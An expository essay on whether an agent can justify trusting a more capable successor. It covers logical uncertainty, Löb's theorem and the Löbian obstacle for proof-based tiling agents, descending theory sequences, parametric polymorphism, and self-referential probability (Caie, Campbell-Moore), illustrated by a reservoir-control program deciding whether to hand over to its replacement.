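# Can Probabilistic Reasoning About Mathematics Justify an Agent's Trust in Its Successors?

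## Why judging a successor involves uncertainty about mathematics

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, or a program. Some agents can create a successor, which is either a later version of themselves or a new agent that takes over part of their work. A program, for example, may rewrite its own code or build another program. Since about 2012, a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have studied what could justify an agent in trusting a successor, especially one that reasons better than the agent does. They draw on mathematical logic and probability theory because the agent's uncertainty about its successor is unusual in that it concerns mathematics.

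For example, a program might manage a reservoir and have one hour each evening to decide how far to open the gates. Its operators propose replacing it with a program that will use a thousand times as much computation for every decision. The old program can read the replacement's entire source code, which contains no random steps, and must decide whether to hand over control of the gates.

The old program is uncertain about ordinary facts, such as how much rain will fall. But even if it had the rainfall, the demand for water and every other input, it would still be uncertain about what the replacement would do with them. The code and the inputs determine the output just as 7 and 8 determine their product, so "on these inputs the replacement opens the gates halfway" is a mathematical statement that is already true or false. The old program could settle it by running the code, but that would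 take a thousand evenings.

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say that an agent has all the power over its successor in one sense, since it decides exactly which successor to make, but that in another sense the successor has all the power, since it is so much more intelligent. If the first agent misjudges the successor's code, it may be unable to correct the mistake later.

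### A coin toss and a digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm the reader knows but whose output the reader does not. The output might depend on a coin toss that the reader did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the reader has not calculated. Someone has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but the reader can work out the digit by reasoning alone.

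Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, while uncertainty about the digit is logical, meaning that it concerns what follows from things the reasoner already knows. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, also describes it as uncertainty about computations, which fits the reservoir case well. Most practical reasoners face both kinds, as the old program does in being uncertain about the rain and about its replacement.

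Although every digit of π is fixed, some probabilities for a digit we haven't computed seem more sensible than others. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of the 10^100th digit. A reasoner who has noticed, but not proved, that the digits of π tend to be evenly spread should assign roughly 10% to the claim that this digit is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues add that if someone felt almost sure it was a 9, without any reason to think so, we would suspect their methods.

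### Why Bayesian theory gives no guidance

Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Bayesian theory doesn't allow φ to have a probability of 10%. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Hence Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ), and Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ gets probability 0.

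This relies on an idealisation called logical omniscience, in which the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates it with a black box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. A Bayesian can be unsure which machine is in the box, but if it knows the machine, it must also know which chute the ball will fall into, however complicated the machine is.

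The old program at the reservoir knows exactly which machine will replace it. An ideal Bayesian with that knowledge would assign probability 0 or 1 to every claim about what the replacement does on given inputs, so it could judge the replacement by its decisions before they were made. The old program has only one hour, which is too little time to work out all those decisions.

One standard argument for the laws of probability makes matters worse. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss, and the argument is that anyone whose beliefs break the laws is open to one. But a bookie who knows a single logical fact that the bettor does not know can already construct a Dutch book, so the argument condemns every reasoner short of omniscience. The obvious repair, which philosophers have proposed since the 1960s, is to demand Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has proved that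 A implies B. This makes 10% permissible. It gives no reason to prefer 10% to 90% before the proof arrives, and that is the period in which the old program has to choose. (Logical inductors, the construction that Garrabrant and colleagues propose, weaken the demand differently, by considering only bookies whose strategies an efficient program could carry out.)

### What arithmetic can express

To prove anything about trust between agents, researchers need a formal language in which an agent can describe programs, including programs like itself. They usually choose Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. If every symbol is assigned a number, then a sentence, a proof or the complete run of a program can be encoded as one very large number, and claims about it become claims of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein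 point out that some sentence of PA is true if and only if the Rube Goldberg machine drops the ball into the top chute. Another is true if and only if the replacement opens the gates halfway. When a program does halt with a certain output, PA can prove that it does, but the length of the proof makes it difficult for the old program to find.

The same language can express provability. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier sentences by a fixed rule, and a simple program can check such a list. So "some number encodes a proof of φ" is a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate as □φ. An agent can therefore describe a successor that acts on proofs with a sentence like "if it opens the gates, then □(opening the gates is safe)".

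Self-reference comes in through the diagonal lemma. Write ⌜G⌝ for the code number of a sentence G. The lemma is that for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

G is equivalent to the claim that G has the property F. To construct G, let d be the function that takes the code of any formula A(x) to the code of A(⌜A⌝), the sentence formed by replacing x with the formula's own code number. Let B(x) be the formula F(d(x)), and let G be B(⌜B⌝). Written out, G is F(d(⌜B⌝)), where d(⌜B⌝) is the code of B(⌜B⌝), which is G.

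Gödel took F(x) to be "there is no proof of the sentence with code x" and obtained a sentence that PA cannot prove if it is consistent. Löb's theorem, which prevents a proof-based agent from vouching for a successor with the same axioms, is proved using the same construction. F need not be about provability. If the language has a symbol for an agent's probabilities, F(x) can be "the agent gives the sentence with code x a probability below one half".

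A coherent probability function P assigns each sentence a number from 0 to 1 under two conditions:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever PA proves φ.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The law about implication follows. If PA proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and not-ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) ≤ 1. Since P(not-ψ) = 1 − P(ψ), P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). P can also be pictured as a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the standard view. Each such theory marks every sentence true or false without contradicting the axioms.

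PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences, and P may give those sentences values strictly between 0 and 1. P gives the correct value, 0 or 1, to any claim about what a particular digit of π is or what a halting program outputs. No program can compute P, because such a program could be used to separate every provable sentence from every refutable one, and logicians have shown that no program can do this.

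A coherent function does not describe the old program or any other real reasoner, but researchers use it partly as a target. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for full coherence only in the limit of unlimited thinking, and for approximate coherence before then. For example, a reasoner who sees that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input should give the two outputs probabilities that add up to at most 1, even if it cannot yet run the program. The idealisation also isolates problems caused by self-reference. If a reasoner with unlimited powers of deduction reaches a contradiction about its own probabilities, more computing time will not solve the problem for a limited reasoner.

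### Deep Blue's programmers

People sometimes judge a program well without foreseeing its output. IBM's programmers built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, without knowing which moves it would make. If they could have predicted its move in every position, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. They did understand how the program searched through possible continuations. According to *Vingean reflection*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, this understanding gave them a justified though abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win.

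The Vingean principle requires that an agent be able to trust a successor through general facts about it, without predicting its particular actions. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Soares and Fallenstein use it to argue against backwards induction, a textbook method in which a planner evaluates a later decision-maker by checking what it would do. An agent that could check this in every scenario would already know all its successor's choices, and the successor would be no smarter than the agent.

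In the formal work, the principle means that an agent may refer to the successor's actions in its reasons only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every" and "there is". The agent may reason that "for every input s and every action a, if the successor does a on s, then a is safe", but it may not use a table of what the successor does on each input. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies the same restriction to the successor's future observations and its internal states.

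A good set of probabilities over a successor's actions is not enough to judge it, as a thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows. You play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, assigning 5% to each will keep you well calibrated. You then play RandomBlue, a machine that picks each move at random according to the probabilities you wrote down. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both opponents, but your expectations about who will win differ. When Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it has found something you missed and become less hopeful of winning, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

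A logically omniscient player could not be in this position, because it would work out from the moves how every game ends. A limited player's belief that Deep Blue will win is based on knowledge of how Deep Blue chooses its moves, which the list of move probabilities doesn't include. This knowledge is still fairly coarse, since Deep Blue's 1996 predecessor also chose moves aimed at winning and lost its match to Kasparov.

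The comparison with the reservoir is also limited because an agent that improves itself, unlike Deep Blue's programmers, will often face a successor that reasons by the same methods it uses, with more time or better hardware. The agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons similarly, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this argument leads to inconsistency in formal systems.

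### Three questions about trust

It is easy to run together three separate questions about an agent that reasons with probabilities.

1. Can its probabilities refer to themselves without contradiction?
2. Can it trust its successor's beliefs? If it learns that the successor will give a claim 90%, should it now give the claim about 90%?
3. Can it trust its successor's decisions, and so prefer to let the successor choose?

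The old program might have an exact and consistent account of its own probabilities and still expect the replacement's forecasts to be worse than its own. Garrabrant and colleagues list self-trust as a requirement separate from self-knowledge, and stronger than it. Self-trust is the expectation that one's later beliefs about a hard problem will be more accurate than one's present ones. They note that Gödel showed strong forms of self-trust to be impossible for systems of formal proof, though human mathematicians seem to trust their future reasoning without much difficulty.

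Trusting a successor's beliefs also doesn't settle whether it should make the decisions. Suppose the replacement program forecasts floods very well but was written to maximise income from hydroelectric power. The old program should adopt its forecasts but keep control of the gates. It is also possible to trust a system's decisions without trusting its beliefs. Deep Blue's programmers could let the machine choose its moves without adopting its numerical score for each position as their own opinion.

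In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study tiling. A property of an agent tiles if it persists because the agent doesn't want to change it in itself or its successors. They doubt that a desirable property usually tiles in isolation, because an argument that it tiles will rely on other features of the agent, which must also persist. A theorem about beliefs alone is therefore unlikely to show that an agent will, or should, hand over its decisions to a successor.

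### How MIRI joined the two problems

Philosophers had written about logical uncertainty for decades before researchers at MIRI came to it through their work on self-modifying programs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats. The paper's most straightforward formalism runs into the Löbian obstacle, which is that a proof-based agent cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms draws only true conclusions.

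By 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had included both logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors in MIRI's research agenda. They argued that people might build a system that then builds more capable ones, in which case everything would depend on how well the first system reasons about its successors. This reasoning has to be logically uncertain because it concerns what a piece of software will do. They admitted that studying successors might seem premature without a general theory of logical uncertainty, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) on logical uncertainty stated that no satisfactory theory existed. But they argued that work on successors could show what such a theory has to deliver. They also reported that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, so switching from proof to probability would not by itself remove the difficulty.

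Fallenstein and Soares recommended starting with proof, although they thought it unlikely that real agents would ever act on formal proofs alone. Proof was the best formal model they had of an agent that reasons about its successor in the abstract. Engineers who need extreme reliability, in autopilot software for instance, often use formal methods, and an agent about to rewrite itself might want something similar. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Vingean reflection added a theoretical reason, which is that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of rational choice, fails to respect the Vingean principle.

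## An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) begin with an agent that has a goal G and a fixed set of axioms T, which includes Peano arithmetic. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that taking it achieves the goal. For an agent A and an action a, the rule is

A does a only if T ⊢ (A does a → G),

where "T ⊢" means "T proves" and the arrow means "implies". The old program at the reservoir would follow this rule if G were "the reservoir never overflows" and it moved the gates only after proving that the movement would keep the water in. In the simplest version the agent has perfect information about its surroundings, so a proof from true axioms guarantees success.

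### Where the soundness schema comes in

Suppose A is deciding whether to build a successor B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. Building B is an action, so A needs a proof in T that it achieves G. Suppose A can also prove that B will take some action, so the only open question is whether that action achieves G. Below, □φ means that T proves φ. A would like to reason as follows.

1. B's code shows that it acts only on proofs. So for every action b, if B does b, then □(B does b → G).
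2. B will do some action b, so □(B does b → G).
3. Therefore, B does b → G.
4. B does b, so G.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. A knows that a proof exists, but to conclude that the proved sentence is true, it also needs the premise □φ → φ, where φ is "B does b → G". Since A cannot predict b, it needs this premise for every action B could take. The soundness schema generalizes this premise to every sentence φ.

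A needs the schema only for proofs it has not seen. If A had B's proof, it could check each line and accept the conclusion. A could insist on checking each of B's proofs before B acts, but then A would have to keep running alongside its replacement, and B could never act faster than A could check.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reach the same step with an agent that compares expected utilities. Their agent has a default action for every observation. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, proposes alternatives, and the agent accepts one only with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. To approve a rewrite that keeps this design, the agent must show that the new version will do at least as well as the agent's own default. The new version will either take the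 default or have a proof that its choice is no worse, so the agent again has to infer that a statement is true because it is provable. Their model also treats leaving the code unchanged as a choice, so an agent that never rewrites itself has the same trouble justifying its own future actions.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is itself provable. Martin Löb answered him three years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with a more general theorem:

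If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. T can prove this implication for Henkin's sentence, so it can also prove the sentence itself.

The proof uses three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions, which hold for PA and for the stronger systems that researchers use in its place:

- (D1) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- (D2) T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
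- (D3) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, which T can reproduce. By D2, T can prove that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be carried out inside T.

Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The proof then goes:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Informally, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
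2. Apply D1 to the left-to-right half: T ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
3. Apply D2 twice: T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
4. D3 gives T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
5. Combine this with the assumption: T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
6. By step 1, the sentence just proved is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ, and D1 gives T ⊢ □ψ.
7. Steps 5 and 6 give T ⊢ φ.

If T proved every instance of its own soundness schema, it would therefore prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. Proving even the single instance "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would make T inconsistent. That instance amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which follows from Löb's theorem, states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

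A might try to use only the instances it needs, one for each action open to B, but Löb's theorem applies to each instance separately. If T proves the instance for b, then T proves "B does b → G" outright, even if b is opening the gates fully during a flood. For a reliable T, this is possible only if the action is harmless or A can prove that B will not take it. Either way, A has to judge B's actions one by one, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in the expected-utility model, the agent would have to prove that the new default is the worst of all possible policies.

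Every sentence that PA proves is true of the whole numbers, and mathematicians can see this by reasoning outside PA, so none of this casts doubt on arithmetic. A cannot act on such outside reasoning, because its rule allows it to act only on what T proves. In a 2015 primer for MIRI, Patrick LaVictoire writes that the theorem matters to the institute because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

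### Weaker axioms at every step

Löb's theorem still allows a system to prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and form Tₙ₊₁ by adding the soundness schema for Tₙ to Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to an agent that uses T₀, which cannot approve any successor by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares count seven rewrites, so a reservoir program that rewrote itself every night would run out of rewrites in a week. They add that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set.

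The successors need not be worse at managing water. The axioms T₇ adds to T₆ are about what T₆ can prove, and few decisions about gates depend on that. A successor with weaker axioms can also have far more computing power. The problem is the countdown, and starting at a higher level does not remove it. An agent could start with all the Tₙ combined, which would let it approve a successor at any finite level, such as the millionth. But it would have to choose a specific level, and the countdown would begin from there.

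### A chain with no bottom

One repair in the 2013 report is an infinite sequence of ever weaker theories, in which each Tₙ should prove the soundness of the next theory, Tₙ₊₁. The obvious definition of Tₙ is PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.

A definition like this picks out exactly one sequence of theories, though it looks circular because each theory's definition refers to the next and the chain never reaches a first case. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* writes up a proof of this by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. But every theory in the obvious sequence is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "at least one Tₙ is consistent".

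1. Each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so each Tₙ proves C.
2. Now reason from PA and C together. Some Tₙ is consistent. It contains PA and proves C, so PA + C is consistent.
3. PA + C has thus proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves not-C.
4. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves both C and not-C.

Step 2 works only if PA can prove that the pattern holds at every n. So in a consistent sequence, the pattern must hold without PA being able to prove it.

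Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a consistent sequence of theories in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next. But Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements about numbers. Agents that relied on theories like these could keep passing a task to their successors forever, even though each had proved that the task would get done.

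Fallenstein's note, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, describes work with Paul Christiano that produced a sound sequence, but one in which each theory proves only the consistency of the next. This is still enough to trust the next theory about any statement of the form "for every k, k has property F", if a program can check F case by case. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this form, some k would be a counterexample. Tₙ₊₁ could verify this by calculation, so it would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can also prove that any statement of this form that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

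"The reservoir never overflows" has the right form if a program can simulate the surroundings, because it means that for every day k, there is no overflow up to day k. Fallenstein and Soares put a more general goal in the same form. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that later rewards count for less, with weights that have a finite, computable total. The claim that one endless stream of reward is worth at least as much as another then becomes a claim about every pair of finite stretches. An agent with such a goal can justify rewrites indefinitely.

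Goals of other kinds are harder. "The repairs to the dam will be finished one day" means that there is a day by which they are finished, and a consistent theory can prove a statement of this kind even when it is false. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state a limit on how far the sequence could be improved. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, ...", where a program can check the remaining condition for any given x and y. "After some date the reservoir never floods again" is a statement of this form. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh also ask about sequences that no program can list, but an agent could not use those.

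### One theory with an unspecified number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff borrowed the name of their other device, parametric polymorphism, from programming, where a polymorphic function works on data of any type. All the agents in the chain use the same theory, T_κ, in which κ is a constant standing for an unspecified whole number. In outline, T_κ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

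An agent that learns of a proof may therefore accept the conclusion with κ reduced by one. The theory is sound whichever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so everything T_κ proves is true. If everything T_κ proves is true when κ is n, then the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so is everything that follows from them.

The agent's goal also has to mention κ. Suppose each version of the reservoir program acts only on a proof that there will be no overflow in the κ days beginning today. Today's version wants to approve tomorrow's, which uses the same theory. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the κ days beginning tomorrow are safe, and today's version can conclude from this that the first κ − 1 of those days are safe. It can check today directly, which brings the total to κ days. The same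 argument works the next day with no loss of axioms, and since the argument is sound for every value of κ, the reservoir never overflows.

But the program itself cannot reach that last conclusion. It proves only that κ days are safe, and someone outside T_κ has to add that κ could have been any number. T_κ does not even prove that κ > 0, since 0 is a permitted value. The device therefore does not help with a goal that doesn't mention κ, such as eventually finishing the repairs. For such a goal, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ", which the agent cannot use without knowing that κ > 0. Löb's theorem still applies to T_κ. The agent can now delegate keeping the water in, if its designers described the job in terms of κ, but it still cannot delegate a job that has to be completed.

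### Does the agent need to prove its successor sound?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the demand for this proof. It argues that A already acts on its own reasoning without a proof that the reasoning is sound, as people do. Soundness depends on how an agent's symbols correspond to things in its environment, and rules for manipulating the symbols cannot guarantee that the correspondence is right. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason flawlessly from its other rules and still be wrong about the game.

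The author concludes that every agent must believe, outside its formal system, that what it proves will turn out true. This belief covers any proof in T, no matter who finds it, so A can leave the search for proofs to B and rely on the results. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, which shows only that the belief cannot become one of T's axioms.

The best reply is from a commenter who asks what the agent would do differently. If the belief doesn't affect A's decisions, A is the agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and it will not build B. If the belief does affect them, A is acting on a larger system T′, which is T plus the claim that T is sound. T′ justifies building agents that act on T, but not agents that, like A, act on T′. A belief that included itself, such as "T together with this very belief is sound", would make the system inconsistent.

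The author answered that B may believe anything as long as it acts only on proofs in T. The commenter thought this made B a deliberately limited version of A, which brings back the descending chain. If A accepted the same limit, it could no longer justify building B.

They also disagreed about the word "trust". The author thought that any definition on which an agent fails to trust itself must be faulty. The commenter took trust to mean willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks, and blamed the failure on the agent's design. The commenter later conceded that it was wrong to insist on a definition that forces the obstacle, and noted that the 2013 report claims only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. The concession is fair, but it does not answer the earlier question. The post has no rule by which its belief would lead A to build B and then lead B, on the same grounds,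 to build its own successor.

The post is more persuasive about how people come to rely on a system of reasoning. It proposes that the agent hold its belief in soundness with less than certainty, test it against experience and revise it when it fails. A system cannot represent such a belief if it can only prove a sentence or fail to prove it.

### Why the authors wanted probabilistic agents

The announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's report, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why they started with proof. If an agent rewrites itself many times, even a small independent risk of disaster at each rewrite accumulates. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 rewrites is about 63%. Statistical testing leaves this kind of risk. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if its axioms are true, the risk does not accumulate. Proof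 also suits a computer chip, where almost everything happens predictably.

First-order logic, the report's formal language, fits the world outside the chip poorly. An agent that manages a real reservoir has to act on forecasts, and it can almost never prove that the water will stay in. The announcement therefore calls the proof-based agent very far from a realistic AI and justifies it by a comparison with chess. Someone who could not describe a perfect player even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of designing one for a real machine.

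One commenter doubted that this model was worth the effort, arguing that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI and that the Chinese economy was as good a stand-in as a theorem-prover. The reply was that a precise model at least lets researchers state what it cannot do. The report's treatment of probability supports this modest claim.

Logic is monotonic, so new premises never invalidate an old proof. An agent can therefore accept a valid proof from a source it doesn't trust, as in the suggester design. Probabilistic reasoning lacks this property. A forecast of light rain may make it reasonable to keep the gates closed, but a second report, of snow melting upstream, may make that reckless. A suggester could mislead the agent by presenting only the evidence that favoured its proposal, even if every item were true. The agent would need to know what the suggester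 had left out, as well as check the argument.

The report's abstract describes its extension to probabilistic environments and expected utility as very crude. The report leaves open what fundamental rule a probabilistic agent should use when deciding whether to modify itself. It also finds no satisfactory rule for how an agent with limited computing power should choose. Such an agent cannot compare every option to find the best, and the report rejects accepting any option that is good enough as too weak a standard. The obvious alternative was the test used by the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change worthwhile, but the report calls that test underspecified.

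## Sentences whose truth depends on the probability assigned to them

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that acts on probabilities does not run into it directly. But if its language has a symbol P for its own probabilities, the diagonal lemma yields a sentence G such that the agent's axioms prove

G ↔ P(G) < 1/2.

In words, G is "the probability of G is below one half". (Strictly, P applies to G's code number.)

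Suppose the agent is coherent and also knows its own probabilities exactly. Whenever P(φ) is below 1/2, it is certain that P(φ) is below 1/2, and whenever P(φ) is 1/2 or more, it is certain of that instead. No value of P(G) is then possible:

1. The axioms prove that G and "P(G) < 1/2" are equivalent, so a coherent agent gives them the same probability.
2. If P(G) is below 1/2, the agent is certain of it, so "P(G) < 1/2" has probability 1. By step 1, P(G) = 1, which is not below 1/2.
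3. If P(G) is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain of it, so "P(G) < 1/2" has probability 0. By step 1, P(G) = 0, which is below 1/2.

An agent that is wrong about its own probabilities avoids the contradiction. It can assign probability 0.3 to both G and the claim that P(G) is below 1/2. G is then true, and the agent is coherent, but it doubts the fact that its own probability for G is below 1/2.

### A successor that depends on its maker's forecast

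The same situation can arise in ordinary life. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts a story from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't pretend, so she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2.

The replacement for the old program at the reservoir could act like Alice's boss. Suppose the old program stores every probability it calculates, and the replacement's code looks up P(O), the probability of the claim O, "the replacement opens the gates tonight". The replacement opens the gates if P(O) < 1/2 and keeps them shut otherwise. The old program has read this code, so it knows that O is true if and only if P(O) < 1/2, and the three steps apply to O.

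This replacement would be easy to build. The gates open if the old program stores 0.3 and stay shut if it stores 0.8. The contradiction shows only that the old program cannot be coherent while also having accurate information about which number it has stored and what the code does.

The replacement doesn't need such odd code either. Suppose the operators of a dam upstream read the old program's forecasts. If P(O) is at least 1/2, they hold back their water to spare the valley, so the lower reservoir stays low and the replacement has no reason to open the gates. If P(O) is below 1/2, they release water, the lower reservoir fills and the replacement opens the gates. O is again true exactly when P(O) is below 1/2.

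The contradiction uses four assumptions:

- **Coherence.** The agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability.
- **Exact self-knowledge.** The agent is certain of the true facts about its own probabilities.
- **Classical truth values.** "P(G) < 1/2" is either true or false, so steps 2 and 3 cover every case.
- **One fixed time.** The probability that G mentions is the one the agent now gives it.

Christiano and colleagues weaken the second assumption so that it requires only approximate self-knowledge.

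A language could also leave out sentences like G, for example by belonging to a hierarchy in which each language can mention only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that neither a hierarchy nor the other standard restriction can easily express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which generalises over all sentences. An agent that follows the Vingean principle needs such general statements about its successor's beliefs. A hierarchy would also bring back the countdown from the proof-based agents, since an agent at level 7 could describe only beliefs from level 6 down. Neither restriction would help with O, which is an ordinary sentence about gates, because the trouble there comes from what the old program knows about the code.

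### Giving up coherence

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) that cases like these can make it rational to have incoherent credences, or degrees of belief. He started from a standard argument for coherence, in which inaccuracy is the distance of credences from the truth, with a true sentence counted as 1 and a false one as 0. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate in every possible world. But an agent's credence in G settles whether G is true. Campbell-Moore reports that Caie therefore concluded that an agent considering a set of credences should count only their inaccuracy in worlds that could be actual if she held them.

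With squared distance as the measure, this rule favours incoherence. Let x be the agent's credence in G and y her credence in not-G.

- If x < 1/2, G is true, and her total inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 1/4.
- If x ≥ 1/2, G is false, and the total is x² + (1 − y)². This is lowest at x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it is exactly 1/4.

Under the rule, the agent should therefore assign credence 1/2 to G and 1 to its negation, which add up to 1.5. The best coherent choice, 1/2 for each, is twice as inaccurate.

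Campbell-Moore replied in the *Philosophical Review* in 2015. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, her reply shows that Caie's rule gives different results for different measures of inaccuracy, conflicts with Dutch book considerations, and leads to failures of rational introspection, which is the agent's knowledge of her own credences. The last objection seems the most damaging, because the conflict between coherence and introspection was a reason to doubt coherence in the first place, and an agent who gives up coherence by following Caie's rule can lose introspection as well. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore adds that the rule can require negative credences, and different credences in logically equivalent sentences. She proposes instead that the agent judge a set of credences by its expected accuracy, calculated from her current credences.

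Every credence in G also exposes the agent to a Dutch book. If her credence is 0.3, a bookie who knows this pays her 30 cents for a promise of a dollar if G is true. G is true, so she loses 70 cents. If her credence is 0.8, the bookie sells her the same promise for 80 cents and never has to pay, because G is false. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent should not bet with her credences in such cases. Alice can follow this advice by refusing to bet on her promotion, but the old program has to bet, because keeping control of the gates and handing it over are both gambles on what the replacement will do.

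Caie's rule has another drawback for a program like this, because it evaluates a belief partly by its effects, as one would an act. Suppose the replacement opened the gates exactly when the old program's forecast was 0.5 or more. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would then both be perfectly accurate, and the rule would rank them equally even if opening the gates would flood the valley.

### Probabilities that are ranges

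In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke published a theory of truth in which the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", never receives a truth value. Campbell-Moore extends his method to probability. Her construction begins with a set of possible worlds and, for each world, a probability distribution over all the worlds, which represents what the agent believes there. No sentence has a value at the start. Sentences that don't mention truth or probability get theirs from the facts of each world. Later stages settle a statement of the form "P(φ) ≥ a" as follows:

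- It becomes true once φ is true in worlds whose total probability is at least a.
- It becomes false once φ is false in worlds whose total probability is more than 1 − a.
- Until one of these happens, it has no value.

For example, someone draws a blue ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells the agent only that the ball isn't yellow. The first stage settles "the ball is blue" in each world. The second settles that the agent assigns that sentence probability 1/2, and the third settles that she is certain she assigns it 1/2. Later stages never change a value already settled, so the process reaches a fixed point, where a further stage would add nothing.

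This process never gives G a value, because settling G requires first settling "P(G) < 1/2", which in turn requires the value of G in enough worlds. At the fixed point, P(G) is constrained only to lie from 0 to 1. Neither "P(G) < 1/2" nor "P(G) ≥ 1/2" holds, so neither step 2 nor step 3 of the contradiction can begin. The final theory still uses classical logic, because Campbell-Moore then counts every unsettled statement of the form "P(φ) ≥ a" as not holding.

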